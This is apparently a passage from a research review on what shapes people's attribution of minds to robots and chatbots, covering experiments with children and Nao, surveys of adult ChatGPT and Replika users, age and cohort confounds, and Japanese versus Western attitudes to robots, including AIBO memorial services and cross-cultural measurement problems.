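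It is also unclear whether experience caused the higher intelligence ratings. The groups differed in gender, with 21 boys and 5 girls among the experienced children and 10 boys and 24 girls among the others. The experienced children also rated the computer and the calculator as more intelligent, so they may have been impressed by technology in general. Families who already thought machines were intelligent may have been more likely to get a robot kit, whether because the child asked for one or because a parent chose to buy it. When Flanagan and colleagues compared children by how many kinds of device they had used, they found no effect.

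### Telling children what a robot lacks

Researchers can avoid these problems by choosing at random which children learn something about a robot. *Transparency about a robot's lack of human psychological capacities* (van Straten, Peter and colleagues, 2020) describes three early attempts that had little effect. In one, children learned about a robot's technology and controlled it themselves, but felt no less companionship with it. In another, children watched someone program a robot and still said that it had feelings and free will. In the third, children's answers did not depend on whether an adult introduced the robot as a machine or as a friend, though where they looked differed subtly.

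Van Straten and colleagues suspected that these explanations did not address children's belief that a robot has a mind. Children can believe this while also believing that people built and control the robot, so learning about its wires and programs gives them no particular reason to doubt that it thinks. The researchers therefore told children directly that a robot could not think or feel.

The researchers tested 144 Dutch children aged 8 and 9. Each child spent about 12 minutes with the humanoid robot Nao, which chatted, mimed sports for the child to guess, told a story and danced. An experimenter interrupted 14 times. With half of the children, she talked about harmless topics, such as the dragons and wizards in fairy tales. With the others, she explained that Nao had no favourite colour, did not care whether it lost a game, could not be happy or sad and could not think about other people.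 Nao said the same things to both groups. Immediately afterwards, a second researcher asked the children to rate statements about Nao from 1 (does not apply at all) to 5 (applies completely).

| What the statements were about | Children who heard harmless remarks | Children who heard what Nao lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Nao thinks, has emotions, makes choices and knows it is a robot | 3.53 | 1.60 |
| Nao is a kind of person and remembers talking, and is not fake or machine-like | 3.53 | 2.22 |
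| Nao is alive | 2.95 | 1.79 |
| Nao is like me | 2.74 | 1.89 |
| Talking to Nao felt like being with a person | 3.78 | 3.46 |
| Nao is trustworthy | 4.33 | 3.89 |
| Nao is a friend | 3.89 | 3.75 |

Every difference except the one for friendship was statistically reliable. The drop in the first row is very large, but it probably overstates the change in what children believed. The experimenter had just told them that Nao couldn't think for itself, and some may have simply repeated this when the next adult asked them about it. Partly for this reason, Van Straten and colleagues included the statements in the second row, which follow the script less closely. The drop there was still substantial. However, when the children placed Nao on a nine-point line from human to machine, the two groups averaged 5.0 and 6.0, so even those who had heard the explanations put Nao nearer the middle than the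 machine end.

The experimenter also demonstrated Nao's limits to the children. She had the child answer "pizza" to a question about fries and pancakes, and pointed out that Nao could not respond properly. She turned Nao to face the other way, and it carried on talking and pointed to where the child no longer was. The children therefore saw Nao fail to respond contingently, and contingency is one of the main agency cues. Even someone with a fixed tracker should attribute less to a robot after that. The experiment shows that a short session can change children's answers about a robot, but not whether the explanations or the failures caused most of the change.

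Two later experiments with children of about the same age varied who gave the information and what it was about. In *Transparent robots* (2023), 276 children aged 8 to 10 met a robot, which told some of them that it was a machine and lacked human psychological capacities. Those children trusted the robot less and, unlike the children in the 2020 experiment, felt less close to it. The researchers' analysis linked both effects to the children anthropomorphizing the robot less. Van Straten and colleagues had avoided having Nao describe itself, because a robot that explains what it is appears to know something about itself. Even so, the robot's description of itself in the 2023 experiment seems to have reduced anthropomorphism.

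In *The wizard and I* (2022), 168 children aged 7 to 10 met Nao, and some learned that a person was operating it. Those who knew saw it as less autonomous and less human-like than the other children did, but no less alive. They felt just as close to it and trusted it just as much. In the Robovie interviews, most children rejected the idea that someone at a computer was controlling the robot. If they had known about the operator, they might have attributed fewer human qualities to Robovie without liking it any less.

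Children's affection for a robot doesn't depend much on what they believe about its mind. A University of Amsterdam (2021) summary of van Straten's doctoral research reports that children may see a robot as a potential friend whatever they know about its limitations. A child's attachment to a robot is therefore poor evidence that explaining those limitations has failed.

None of this shows how long the change lasts. In the 2020 experiment, the children met Nao once and answered immediately. After all of them had taken part, the researchers gave the whole class the same explanation, which left no uninformed group for a later comparison. They also didn't ask about a different robot, so a child could have learned that Nao cannot think but drawn no conclusion about other machines.

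Lessons about AI at school could provide a better test, because they can continue for weeks and cover many machines. Jayathilake and Ma describe a proposal by Hong and colleagues that a chatbot's mistakes also teach children, because the mistakes conflict with what the children believed and force them to revise it. That may be optimistic, since some children explain such failures as tiredness or hunger, which resolves the conflict and lets them keep believing that the machine has a mind. Jayathilake and Ma call for research that follows children over time, which could show whether revising the belief or explaining away the failure lasts longer.

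### Adults who use chatbots

Clara Colombatto and Stephen Fleming surveyed 300 US adults for a paper published in 2024 and found that people who used ChatGPT more often were more likely to think it was conscious. Colombatto explained in Imprint's *Tool or conscious entity?* that they had expected frequent users to see it increasingly as a tool. Overall, 67% of participants attributed some degree of consciousness to it.

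That percentage depends on a generous definition of "some". *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models*, a follow-up, uses the same scale and describes it as running from 1 ("clearly does not have conscious experiences") to 100 ("clearly has conscious experiences"). People can pick a low number because they think ChatGPT is slightly conscious, or because they think it probably isn't but aren't sure. The percentage is therefore compatible with the median estimate of 5% in Dreksler and colleagues' survey.

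Colombatto says the direction of cause is unknown. Frequent conversations may persuade people that ChatGPT is conscious, or people who already suspect that it is may talk to it more. Jayathilake and Ma cite another study in which more frequent users perceived text chatbots as more human-like, but that study also leaves the direction of cause unknown. A comparison of ten countries found no link between usage and attributed consciousness.

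An experiment that controls how much people use a chatbot could show whether use leads people to see a mind in it, or seeing a mind in it leads them to use it more. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025) came close to this. It randomly assigned 183 US adults to spend at least 10 minutes a day for 21 days either talking to Replika, a companion chatbot, or playing word games. On days 7, 14 and 21, they rated how conscious, capable and human-like Replika or the games seemed.

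The experiment was designed to study people's social lives, and it can't show whether using Replika changed how much of a mind people attributed to it. Participants gave no ratings before their first conversation, and the other group rated word games instead of Replika. (They anthropomorphized the games to some extent, perhaps as opponents.) A third group that rated Replika after only a brief introduction would have provided the missing comparison.

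Participants who most wanted company or support on the first day went on to anthropomorphize Replika more (a correlation of 0.40), but this wish did not reliably predict their ratings of the word games. Loneliness did not predict ratings of Replika (0.03). The social motive that Epley and colleagues describe therefore seems to depend on wanting company rather than lacking it. Participants who already believed that AI has agency also anthropomorphized Replika more, which makes it more plausible that belief leads to use, and not only that use leads to belief.

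*How AI Companionship Develops* (2025) questioned the same people repeatedly. Participants who already had an AI companion talked to a new chatbot for four weeks. In the first week, they rated it much as they rated their own companion. In the second week, the ratings diverged on 16 of 22 measures, including anthropomorphism. By the third and fourth weeks, the difference in anthropomorphism was no longer statistically reliable, so a two-week study would have given a different impression. The participants seem to have started from what they expected of such chatbots and then adjusted to this one, much as Meltzoff and colleagues suggest infants do with a robot. Adjusting to one chatbot falls short of recalibration, which would also change what people expect of the next one.

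Exposure may also change how people think about themselves. In *Large language models have divergent effects on self-perceptions of mind*, adults rated their own mental capacities more highly after exposure to language models and saw the attributes of a mind as less unique to humans. Festerling and Siraj similarly suggest that talking devices could change children's idea of what is distinctively human. These judgments were about human minds, though, and someone can decide that planning is not unique to humans without thinking that a chatbot feels anything.

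Contact with machines and explanations of them seem to affect these judgments differently. Children who had more contact with machines attributed more intelligence to them in Bernstein's research, and adults who had more contact attributed more consciousness in Colombatto and Fleming's, but some other research found no detectable difference. No experiment reviewed here shows that contact causes the increase. Explaining how a robot works has mostly had no effect, but children attribute less to a robot when they are told that it lacks a mind or see who operates it. This would make sense if conversation gives people signs of agency and an explanation gives them a reason to discount those signs. If so, "experience with machines" is too broad to use as a single measure, because an hour of chatting and an hour of programming could shift the same person's judgments in opposite directions.

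### Age, generation and calendar year

Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues (2025), in *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds*, put the same questions to representative samples of 1,232 US adults in late 2021 and 1,169 in spring 2023. People attributed more mental faculties to AI in the second survey, and one in five believed that some existing AI systems were sentient, meaning able to have good and bad experiences.

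The second survey excluded everyone who had taken part in the first, so it shows that the population changed but not which people did. The surveys were about 18 months apart, which is too short for ageing or generational change to matter much. Something about the period is a more likely cause. In June 2022, a Google engineer publicly argued that the company's chatbot was sentient, and ChatGPT came out that November.

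The machines had changed as well as the public. Someone asked about "AI" in 2021 may have pictured a voice assistant that set timers, while someone asked in 2023 may have pictured a program that could hold a conversation. Even people whose standards had not changed would attribute more mind to a machine that gave more cues of agency. To find out whether the public's standards have changed, researchers would need to ask about the same machine each time, for example by showing a recording of one robot in every survey.

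Differences between age groups are harder still to interpret. In *Do People Think ChatGPT Is Conscious?*, 74% of 1,736 Polish adults attributed at least minimal consciousness to ChatGPT, and older people were slightly more sceptical. Perhaps people become more sceptical as they age. Or perhaps those who grew up before computers could talk have always been more sceptical and always will be, which is an effect of birth cohort. Repeating the survey helps less than one might expect. Suppose that two surveys, 20 years apart, produced these invented averages on a scale of 1 to 100:

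| | 2025 | 2045 |
|---|---|---|
| 40-year-olds | 30 | 40 |
| 60-year-olds | 20 | 30 |

One explanation is that people's ratings fall by 10 points between the ages of 40 and 60, while better machines raise everyone's ratings by 10 points between 2025 and 2045. Another is that each person's ratings stay the same for life, but each generation gives ratings 10 points higher than the one born 20 years earlier. Both explanations fit all four numbers. Following the same individuals would not show which is right, because people who were 40 in 2025 would average 30 in both years under either explanation.

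A person's age is the year of the survey minus the year of birth, so a steady trend in any one of these can be re-described as trends in the other two. To separate their effects, researchers have to use other information, such as which machines people have used, or change one of the causes in an experiment. The University of Waterloo's announcement of Colombatto and Fleming's results lists variation within the same people over time as a question for future research. Following the same people would show whether individuals change, but not whether they changed because they were older or because chatbots had improved.

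### Does learning replace the first response?

A child may stop saying that robots can feel because her first impression has changed, or because she has learned to overrule an impression she still has. Van Straten and colleagues' results weakly suggest the second. The explanations lowered children's ratings of Nao's ability to think, feel and choose by 1.93 points, but lowered their ratings of how much it had felt like talking to a person by only 0.32. However, both ratings are self-reports, and an encounter can feel sociable without giving an impression of a mind.

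A more direct way to look for a suppressed response is to limit the time people have to correct it, as research on what people consider alive has done. In 2009, Robert Goldberg and Sharon Thompson-Schill published experiments in which university students had to decide quickly whether things were alive. The students were slower and less accurate with plants than with animals, and they had more trouble with nonliving things that move than with those that do not. Plants and moving nonliving things also confuse young children. Biology professors had less trouble with plants than the students did, but they still did worse with plants than with animals, and they had about as much trouble as the students with moving nonliving things.

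Decades of expertise reduced but did not remove one childish tendency, and left the other about the same. This fits better with the idea that the child's way of thinking survives and competes with the adult's when people are in a hurry. It is hard to explain if the adult concept of life simply replaces the child's.

A 2008 study of Alzheimer's disease by Deborah Zaitchik and Gregg Solomon offers similar evidence. People with the disease were more likely than healthy older people to call some inanimate things alive and to associate life with movement or activity, as young children do. One interpretation is that this early response persists into adulthood and the disease weakened their ability to suppress it. But Alzheimer's disease also destroys knowledge. Patients who had lost much of what they knew about biology might have relied on the most obvious feature of living things, which is that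 many of them move.

These findings apply only partly to machines. Both studies concerned life, and children who deny that a robot is alive often say that it can think. Researchers can also count a hurried "not alive" about a plant as an error because plants are known to be alive, but there is no agreed answer about whether machines have minds. Researchers could still test whether people attribute more mental abilities to a robot when rushed, but they could not assume that slower answers were more accurate.

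A response that survives expertise may still have been learned rather than being innate. Someone who moves from France to Britain may look the wrong way before crossing the road for years, especially when hurrying. Similarly, people could learn in infancy to treat responsive things as agents, and find the habit very hard to unlearn. Evidence of suppression would therefore count against complete recalibration, but it would not show that the response evolved.

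*The Embodied Hijack*, a paper that argues for an evolved response, cites research in which people continued to attribute mental states to a system after learning that it was artificial. This is weaker evidence of suppression than it may seem, because people can know that something is artificial and still sincerely think it has a mind, as the early experiments with children showed. The paper also cites a review in which users attributed beliefs and goals to systems while acknowledging that the systems had none. This is closer to what we would expect from suppression, but those users may have been speaking loosely, like someone who says that a chess program "wants" the centre of the board.

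In a more decisive experiment, researchers could record people's hurried and unhurried judgments about whether a robot can feel, teach half of the people about robots for several months, and then repeat both measures with that robot and an unfamiliar one. If teaching lowered only the unhurried judgments, people would have learned to overrule an impression they still had. If it also lowered the hurried judgments, including those about the unfamiliar robot, the impression itself would have changed.

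## Japan, animism and attitudes to robots

If experience can change which things people credit with minds, people who grow up in cultures with different ideas about objects should judge machines differently. Japan is the usual example. In the popular account, Japanese people love robots because they learned from Shinto and Buddhism that objects can have spirits, while Westerners fear robots because they learned from Christianity that humans are unique.

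This account combines several claims that need separate evidence: that Japan has a living tradition of cultural animism, that people raised in it attribute minds to robots more readily, and that they like robots and treat them well as a result. Someone can be fond of a car without thinking it has a mind, or think that a robot has a mind and dislike it for that reason.

### The animism thesis

Yam, Tan and colleagues (2023) give a recent version of the thesis in *Cultural Differences in People's Reactions and Applications of Robots*. They write that early societies in both East and West may have believed that spirits animated the natural world. Shinto, Japan's indigenous religion, and Buddhism kept the idea that humans live alongside such spirits. In Shinto, *kami*, or divinity, lives in seas, mountains and flowers. Western thought moved towards ranking things by their worth, as in the medieval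 "great chain of being", which rose from rocks through plants, animals and humans to angels and God.

Yam and colleagues see anthropocentrism, the belief that humans are set apart from and above other things, as the modern successor to that ranking. It gives people two reasons to be wary of robots. They may treat machines as outsiders, much as they treat people from a rival group, and they may see a capable machine as a threat to their jobs and to their sense of being special.

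The best-known term for the thesis is "techno-animism", from the anthropologist Anne Allison. In *Millennial Monsters* (2006), she used it to describe how Japanese consumer culture gives spirits to gadgets, toys and cartoon characters. Gygi (2018), in *Robot Companions*, notes that Allison was also writing about capitalism, since companies profit from goods that seem alive. The anthropologist Jennifer Robertson gave Shinto a larger role. In a passage Gygi quotes, she writes that kami can infuse dolls, cars and robots as well as trees and rocks, and that *inochi*, the Japanese word for life, can refer to the most essential quality of a made object. On this view, a robot is a living thing within the Shinto universe.

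Being alive in this sense is different from having thoughts or feelings. A rock can have vital energy without remembering or fearing anything. So even if Robertson is right about Shinto, its influence should show up more clearly when researchers ask whether a robot has a soul than when they ask whether it can plan or feel pain.

### An ancient tradition or a recent one

Gygi doubts that the tradition is as old or as continuous as the thesis requires. Historians know very little about early Shinto, and what people now call Shinto has a long history of mixing with Buddhism. He traces the picture of an egalitarian nature religion to Japanese intellectuals who wrote from the 1970s to the 1990s and wanted to connect modern Japanese identity with an original faith. He cites the religion scholar Inken Prohl, who thinks it highly improbable that the ancient Japanese had a belief system we could usefully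 call animistic.

He also questions some popular examples. Several authors cite a robot priest at a cemetery in Yokohama as evidence that Japanese people see humans and machines as sharing one spiritual world. But the robot was a Buddhist monk, not a Shinto priest, and its designer and the chapel's curator gave an Australian journalist a more practical explanation, which was that it never missed an anniversary, never made a mistake and cost the customer nothing.

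In the early 1980s, many Japanese factories held ceremonies to consecrate new robots, but they stopped as robots became common. If managers had held the ceremonies because they believed each robot had a spirit, they should have held more as the number of robots grew. The robots' novelty seems a better explanation, though factories may have stopped because the ceremonies took too much time.

A rival account gives government and industry a larger role. *Religion-related Values Differently Influence Moral Attitude for Robots* (Ikari, Sato and colleagues, 2023) summarises an argument by Selma Šabanović and colleagues that deliberate policy and communication may have produced Japan's identity as a "robot nation". Gygi makes the related argument that scholars who explain modern techno-animism through ancient animism repeat the Japanese government's attempt to brand the country as a robot kingdom.

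Companies have also worked to make robots seem alive. White and Katsuno (2021), in *Toward an Affective Sense of Life*, an ethnography of robot makers and users, describe how Sony's engineers designed the robot dog AIBO to give a *seimeikan*, or "sense of life". They gave it emotional expressions, four stages of growth and a personality that depended on how its owner treated it. They also wanted it to be unpredictable, so one design rule was that it should sometimes say nasty things back to its owner. An owner who thought AIBO had a will of its own was responding to cues Sony had built in, and owners in other countries might well have responded the same way.

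In both accounts, people learn their attitudes to robots, either from religious tradition or from policy and marketing. If religious tradition is the source, the Japanese people with the most animistic beliefs should be the most sympathetic to robots. If policy and marketing are the source, sympathy should depend more on which robots and campaigns people have encountered, and it could change within a generation. Both can also contribute, since a government may choose a slogan because it fits what people already believe. Ikari and colleagues add that Japanese policy cannot explain differences among Americans, such as why the more anthropocentric ones care less about how people treat robots.

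### What a memorial service expresses

Japanese temples have held memorial services for robot dogs, which is evidence for the animism thesis. White and Katsuno describe one that the Buddhist priest Ōi Bungen conducted for 109 AIBOs in spring 2018, in front of about fifty people. The robots sat in rows on a long altar covered in white linen. Ōi chanted from the Lotus Sutra, a Buddhist scripture, to comfort their spirits and then freed them from their mechanical bodies. A small humanoid robot recited the closing sutra.

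The service was also a way to get parts for repairing other AIBOs. Sony had discontinued AIBO in 2006 and stopped repairing it. Norimatsu Nobuyuki, a former Sony employee, set up a company to repair the robots with parts from those that were beyond saving. Some owners found it hard to give up an AIBO for this, so Norimatsu asked Ōi for help. After each service, the company's staff, who outnumbered the owners present, packed the robots into boxes and took them away as "organ donors".

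A ritual for a robot doesn't show that its owner believed it had a mind, because rituals can also mark a loss, show gratitude, or make it easier to part with something. Japanese people have held services for worn-out sewing needles since at least the Edo period, which began in 1603, and few people would conclude that they think needles can feel pain. Similarly, someone who breaks a bottle of champagne over a ship's bow and wishes "her" well isn't claiming that the ship has experiences.

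White and Katsuno see amusement as central to how owners and their robots interact. By amusement they mean a willingness to be charmed by a robot and to play along as if it were alive. They argue that owners remain aware of the difference between artificial and living things while combining the two in the idea of a living robot. This resembles the "dual consciousness" that Jayathilake and Ma describe in children who use chatbots.

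Gygi reaches a similar conclusion from religious statues. Priests consecrate a Buddhist icon in an "eye-opening" ceremony, after which worshippers treat it as the real presence of the Buddha, but nobody expects it to move. In one story, a statue stepped down from its altar in 1082 and joined the priest Eikan as he walked around it, and Eikan was so astonished that he stopped walking. The story is memorable because statues do not normally move. Gygi therefore thinks that Japan has a long history of techniques for making objects seem animate, and that Japanese people distinguish animate from inanimate things much as everyone else does.

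Ikari and colleagues' survey suggests that religious practice and animistic belief are only loosely connected. Among Japanese respondents, animism correlated weakly with how often people visited temples, shrines or churches (0.13) and much more strongly with belief in gods, spirits and souls (0.55). Yam and colleagues report that over 80% of Japanese people take part in some Shinto practices, but 74.5% of the Japanese respondents in Ikari and colleagues' survey said they were not religious.

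The owners may still have held such beliefs. Many of them told researchers that their AIBO had its own personality, spirit or heart. A memorial service can reflect sincere belief, play or a mixture of the two, so researchers have to ask people what they think.

### Early surveys

The first surveys did not find that Japanese people were especially fond of robots, according to the review in *Cross-Cultural Differences in Comfort with Humanlike Robots* (Castelo and Sarvary, 2022). In a small six-country survey that Christoph Bartneck and colleagues published in 2005, Americans had the most positive attitudes to robots, Mexicans had the most negative, and Japanese people were in between.

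In a 2009 study by Karl MacDorman and colleagues, Japanese participants rated robots as warmer than American participants did, according to Ikari and colleagues (country and rating correlated at 0.39). This result is closer to the stereotype, but MacDorman's team titled their article *Does Japan really have robot mania?* and wrote of "misperceptions of Western journalists".

Later comparisons that Castelo and Sarvary cite gave results in both directions:

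- Japanese and European people had similarly positive attitudes to robots in general, but Japanese people were more likely to say that a robot should look human.
- British people had more negative feelings about humanoid robots than Japanese people did.
- Australians who met a very humanlike robot found it more likeable than Japanese people did, and also more humanlike.
- Americans were more comfortable than Japanese people with robots described as curious or friendly.
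- In a comparison with Germans and Americans, Japanese people were the most comfortable with robots in daily life, while Americans were the most interested in buying one.

Some of the disagreement probably arises because the surveys asked about different robots and different attitudes, including wanting to own a robot, finding one likeable and being happy to have robots around. Only one survey in the review bears directly on mind attribution. In 2008, Tatsuya Nomura and colleagues reported that Japanese participants were more likely than Koreans or Americans to assume that robots have human characteristics such as autonomy and emotional capacity. The difference between Japanese and American participants fits the animism thesis, but the Korean result fits less well with a general contrast between East and West.

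### Comfort with humanlike robots

Castelo and Sarvary suspected that the earlier results were mixed because attitudes depend on how human a robot seems. If Americans think of humans and machines as separate categories, a humanlike robot should bother them more than it bothers Japanese people. Castelo and Sarvary ran three online studies to test this. Participants saw a picture of a robot and said how creeped out, uneasy and unnerved they would feel interacting with it. The researchers reversed the answers to give a comfort score from 0 to 10.

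The first study had 250 American and 143 Japanese participants. Each saw one of three home robots, which a research database rates for physical human likeness on a scale of 0 to 100: Jibo (1), Kuri (23) and Nadine (97), an android with humanlike skin and hair. The second study, with 200 Americans and 193 Japanese, used Kuri, Nadine and a photograph of the roboticist who had built Nadine in her own likeness. Some participants read that the woman in the photograph was human, while others read that she was a robot. In the third, with 201 Americans and 202 Japanese, everyone saw the humanoid robot Pepper. Half read that it could understand and express emotions and half that it could not. The average comfort scores were:

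| Study | What participants saw | Americans | Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Jibo | 7.24 | 6.15 |
| 1 | Kuri | 7.20 | 6.22 |
| 1 | Nadine | 4.87 | 5.47 |
| 2 | Kuri | 6.77 | 6.97 |
| 2 | Nadine | 3.34 | 5.19 |
| 2 | Woman described as a robot | 4.61 | 5.68 |
| 2 | Same woman described as human | 8.35 | 7.42 |
| 3 | Pepper without emotions | 6.78 | 5.02 |
| 3 | Pepper with emotions | 5.86 | 5.64 |

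In the first study, Americans were reliably more comfortable than Japanese participants with Jibo and Kuri, the two robots that looked least human, but there was no reliable difference for Nadine. This contradicts the idea that Japanese people are more comfortable with robots of every kind. However, the Japanese participants answered in English, so they may not have been typical. When the second study used a Japanese translation, the difference for Kuri disappeared.

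Human likeness reduced comfort more among Americans than among Japanese participants. In the second study, Americans were 3.43 points less comfortable with the very humanlike Nadine than with Kuri. The difference for Japanese participants was smaller, at 1.78 points, but still statistically reliable. In the third study, Americans were less comfortable with Pepper when it had emotional abilities, while Japanese participants were somewhat more comfortable, though the Japanese result was borderline (p = 0.058, or 0.044 after controlling for age and gender). Even so, Japanese participants were no more comfortable with the emotional Pepper than Americans were.

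The third study also asked, before participants saw Pepper, whether robots have a mind, a soul and consciousness. On scales from 0 ("not at all") to 10 ("completely"), the averages were:

| | Americans | Japanese |
|---|---|---|
| Mind | 2.25 | 2.97 |
| Soul | 0.71 | 2.93 |
| Consciousness | 1.38 | 3.24 |

Japanese participants gave higher ratings on all three questions. The difference was largest for the soul (2.22 points) and smallest for the mind (0.72), as we would expect if the tradition concerns spirit more than thought. The tradition does not so clearly explain the difference for consciousness (1.86), which was nearly as large as for the soul. But all the Japanese averages were well below the middle of the scale, so the typical Japanese participant was less dismissive of the idea that robots have minds but did not endorse it.

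The evidence is thin for Castelo and Sarvary's suggestion that seeing robots as more lifelike makes Japanese people more comfortable with humanlike ones. Among those who read about the emotional Pepper, Japanese participants who attributed more mind, soul and consciousness to robots were somewhat more comfortable with it (a correlation of 0.25), while the link among Americans was close to zero (0.08). With about a hundred people in each group, chance could easily produce a gap of that size. In the second study, people who saw robots as more lifelike were also more comfortable with them, but this did not account for the whole difference between the countries. The study was not designed to test whether making a robot seem more lifelike would change how comfortable people felt.

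### Moral care

Ikari and colleagues asked instead whether it is wrong to mistreat a robot. They surveyed 3,781 adults aged 19 to 60, 1,802 in the United States and 1,979 in Japan. Respondents saw pictures of three humanoid robots, then read thirteen short descriptions, such as someone firing a pellet gun at a robot in the woods or making fun of a robot that draws badly. They rated each from completely acceptable to completely unacceptable. The researchers called the result "moral care for robots."

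Japanese respondents showed more moral care for robots than Americans did, by about half a standard deviation (d = 0.54). This is a moderate difference, with plenty of overlap between the countries. In both countries, people who reported more concern for others also showed more care for robots, but the Americans reported more of this concern, so self-reported compassion does not explain the difference.

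Animism does not seem to explain the difference, because the researchers found that the countries did not differ reliably on questionnaires about animism and anthropomorphism. The animism questionnaire asked about habits such as feeling that a handmade object contains part of its maker's soul or pitying an old possession when throwing it away. The anthropomorphism questionnaire asked how far things such as the ocean, a cheetah, a car or the average robot have intentions, emotions, free will or consciousness.

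This result does not rule out a difference in beliefs about robots. Most of the anthropomorphism questions were about animals and nature, so a difference on robots might not show up in the overall score. The researchers also left out a set of animism questions about divinity in nature, because they did not want to measure specifically Shinto beliefs. That was reasonable for a fair comparison, but the countries may differ on exactly those beliefs. The survey does count against the broader claim that Japanese people are more inclined to treat objects of all kinds as if they were alive.

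Americans scored higher on anthropocentrism, by about a third of a standard deviation. They agreed more strongly with statements such as that humans are superior to all other animals. Ikari and colleagues then combined the animism and anthropomorphism questionnaires into one score, which they called animism, and tested how well it and anthropocentrism predicted moral care within each country. They controlled for age, gender, education, empathy and experience with robots:

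| | United States | Japan |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropocentrism | −0.22 | −0.06 |
| Animism | −0.07 | 0.19 |

Each figure is the expected change in moral care, in standard deviations, when the predictor rises by one standard deviation. People who were more anthropocentric cared less about robots in both countries, though the link was much weaker in Japan. (The article's main text gives the Japanese coefficient as .06, but its detailed table gives a negative value, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.10 to −0.02.) People who were more animistic cared more about robots in Japan and slightly less in the United States.

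Ikari and colleagues' figures suggest that anthropocentrism explains only a small part of the difference between the countries, although they call it the main driver. Americans scored 0.34 standard deviations higher on anthropocentrism. Even with the stronger American coefficient of 0.22, this would lower their moral care by only about 0.07 standard deviations (0.34 × 0.22), out of a gap of roughly half a standard deviation. Differences in animism cannot explain the rest, because the two countries had the same average.

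Animism had opposite effects in Japan and the United States, which suggests that how people respond to the idea that things are alive depends on what they have learned from those around them. A Japanese person who feels that objects have something like a soul may take this as a reason to treat them gently, as the memorial services encourage people to do. It is less clear why animistic Americans care slightly less about robots. Ikari and colleagues suggest that people in a culture with a sharp boundary between humans and machines may reject a robot that seems to cross it, but did not test this.

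Experience with robots did not explain the national difference either, because respondents in the two countries reported about the same amount of contact with robots and robot-related media. In both countries, those who reported more contact showed slightly less moral care. Perhaps familiarity makes a robot seem more like equipment, or people who build and program robots had a less sentimental view of them to begin with.

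People may also object to mistreating a robot without believing that it has a mind. One of the thirteen descriptions was of someone leaving a robot outdoors in the rain, which a person might object to because it is wasteful. Someone may also condemn mocking a robot because it shows bad character. Since the survey did not ask respondents what they thought the pictured robots could feel, it can't show whether Japanese people cared more about the robots because they thought the robots could feel more.

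### Blame for a robot's decisions

Komatsu, Malle and Scheutz (*Blaming the Reluctant Robot*, 2021) measured both moral judgments and mind attribution. Participants read about a coal mine where a repairman or a repair robot could save four miners by taking an action that would kill another. They said whether the action was permissible, learned what the repairman or robot had decided, and said how much blame he or it deserved. When explaining their answers, some said that a robot was not a proper target for moral judgment, for example because it was just a machine or because its designers were responsible.

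In the second of two experiments run in both countries, 18.7% of Japanese participants who judged the robot rejected it as a target in this way, compared with 25.1% of Americans. In both countries, people blamed the robot more than the human for refusing to act (23.7 points against 14.3 on average), but blamed them about equally for acting. The American effect was not statistically reliable on its own, though earlier American studies had found the same pattern. Komatsu and colleagues had predicted that the two countries would be similar because they think that cultures differ in their norms and in their beliefs about robots, but that people work out blame through more general ways of reasoning about causes, intentions and reasons.

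Participants in both countries also rated robots in general on the capacities that had most strongly defined experience and agency in Gray and colleagues' surveys. On scales from 1 to 10, Japanese participants gave robots higher ratings than Americans did for experience (3.45 against 2.17) and agency (7.28 against 5.96). This is the most direct evidence of a national difference in mind attribution, but some of the difference may be due to age, generation or education. The Japanese participants were students with an average age of 21, while the Americans were online workers with an average age of 37.

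Differences in the mental capacities people attributed to robots did not explain why the countries differed in how often people rejected the robot as a target of blame, or in what they considered permissible. Accepting a robot as something to blame therefore seems to be partly separate from believing that it can feel or think. Japanese participants were also more likely to have pictured a machine-like robot while reading, so their higher ratings did not come from imagining something more human.

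### Two ways of understanding "mind"

Japanese and American people may also mean different things when they say that a robot has a mind. Spatola, Marchesi and Wykowska (2022), in *Different models of anthropomorphism across cultures and ontological limits in current frameworks*, looked for such a difference among 153 people from Korea and Japan and 160 from Germany and the United States. Participants saw thirteen scenes of iCub, a childlike humanoid robot, in everyday situations. They judged how well each scene fitted a mechanical description ("iCub is scanning the environment") and a mental one ("iCub is interested in these objects"). They also moved a slider between the outlines of a robot and a human.

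Western participants with more animistic beliefs rated iCub as more human, but animism was only weakly related to their preference for mental descriptions. East Asian participants with more animistic beliefs preferred mental descriptions, but did not see iCub as any more human. The statistical model explained 13% of the variation in Western participants' ratings of how human iCub was, but almost none of it among East Asians. It explained 3.5% of the variation in preference for mental descriptions among Western participants and 12% among East Asians.

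Spatola and colleagues conclude that Westerners may take the question "Does this robot have a mind?" to be about how human the robot is, while East Asians may take it to be about whether the robot can think and have emotions. If so, an American who answers "no" and a Japanese person who answers "yes" may still agree about what the robot can do.

This reading is plausible, but the study was fairly small. Only 54 of the participants were Japanese, so the East Asian results come mostly from Koreans, and Nomura's survey found that Koreans and Japanese people made different assumptions about robots. East Asian participants in this study were also slightly more animistic than Western ones, unlike in Ikari and colleagues' survey. Different questions may explain this, since Spatola and colleagues asked about spirits living in the sea and the mountains, while Ikari and colleagues deliberately left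 out beliefs of that kind.

### Whether the answers are comparable

Spatola and colleagues' conclusion raises a problem for every comparison in this section. A difference in average scores shows a difference in opinion only if the questionnaire has measurement invariance, which means that it measures the same thing in the same way in each group. A simple model of how someone answers a question is:

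answer = *a* + *b* × opinion + error

Here *b* is how much the answer rises as the person's opinion gets stronger, and *a* is the answer's starting point before opinion is taken into account. To compare how opinions relate to something else, such as moral care, *b* must be the same in both groups. To compare the groups' average opinions, *a* must be the same as well.

Suppose that Americans and Japanese people hold the same opinion of a robot, worth 2 points, and that *b* is 1 in both countries. If the Japanese translation uses a word with a broader meaning, *a* might be 1 in Japan and 0 in the United States. The difference in wording alone would then make the Japanese average 3 and the American average 2.

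The English word "mind" and the Japanese word *kokoro* cover different ranges of meaning. The Japanese version of Ikari and colleagues' questionnaire uses *kokoro* to ask whether a computer has "a mind of its own", but White and Katsuno translate it as "heart" when they write about the robot dog AIBO. An owner who feels that a robot dog has heart may not be claiming that it reasons. Researchers often check a translation by having a second translator put the questions back into English, as Castelo and Sarvary did in their second study. This catches mistakes, but it can't remove the difference in meaning between the two words.

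A questionnaire's reliability in each country is not enough either. The moral care questions had a Cronbach's alpha of 0.96 in the United States and 0.95 in Japan, so people who objected strongly to one kind of mistreatment tended to object strongly to the others. The answers could be this consistent in both countries even if *a* differed between them.

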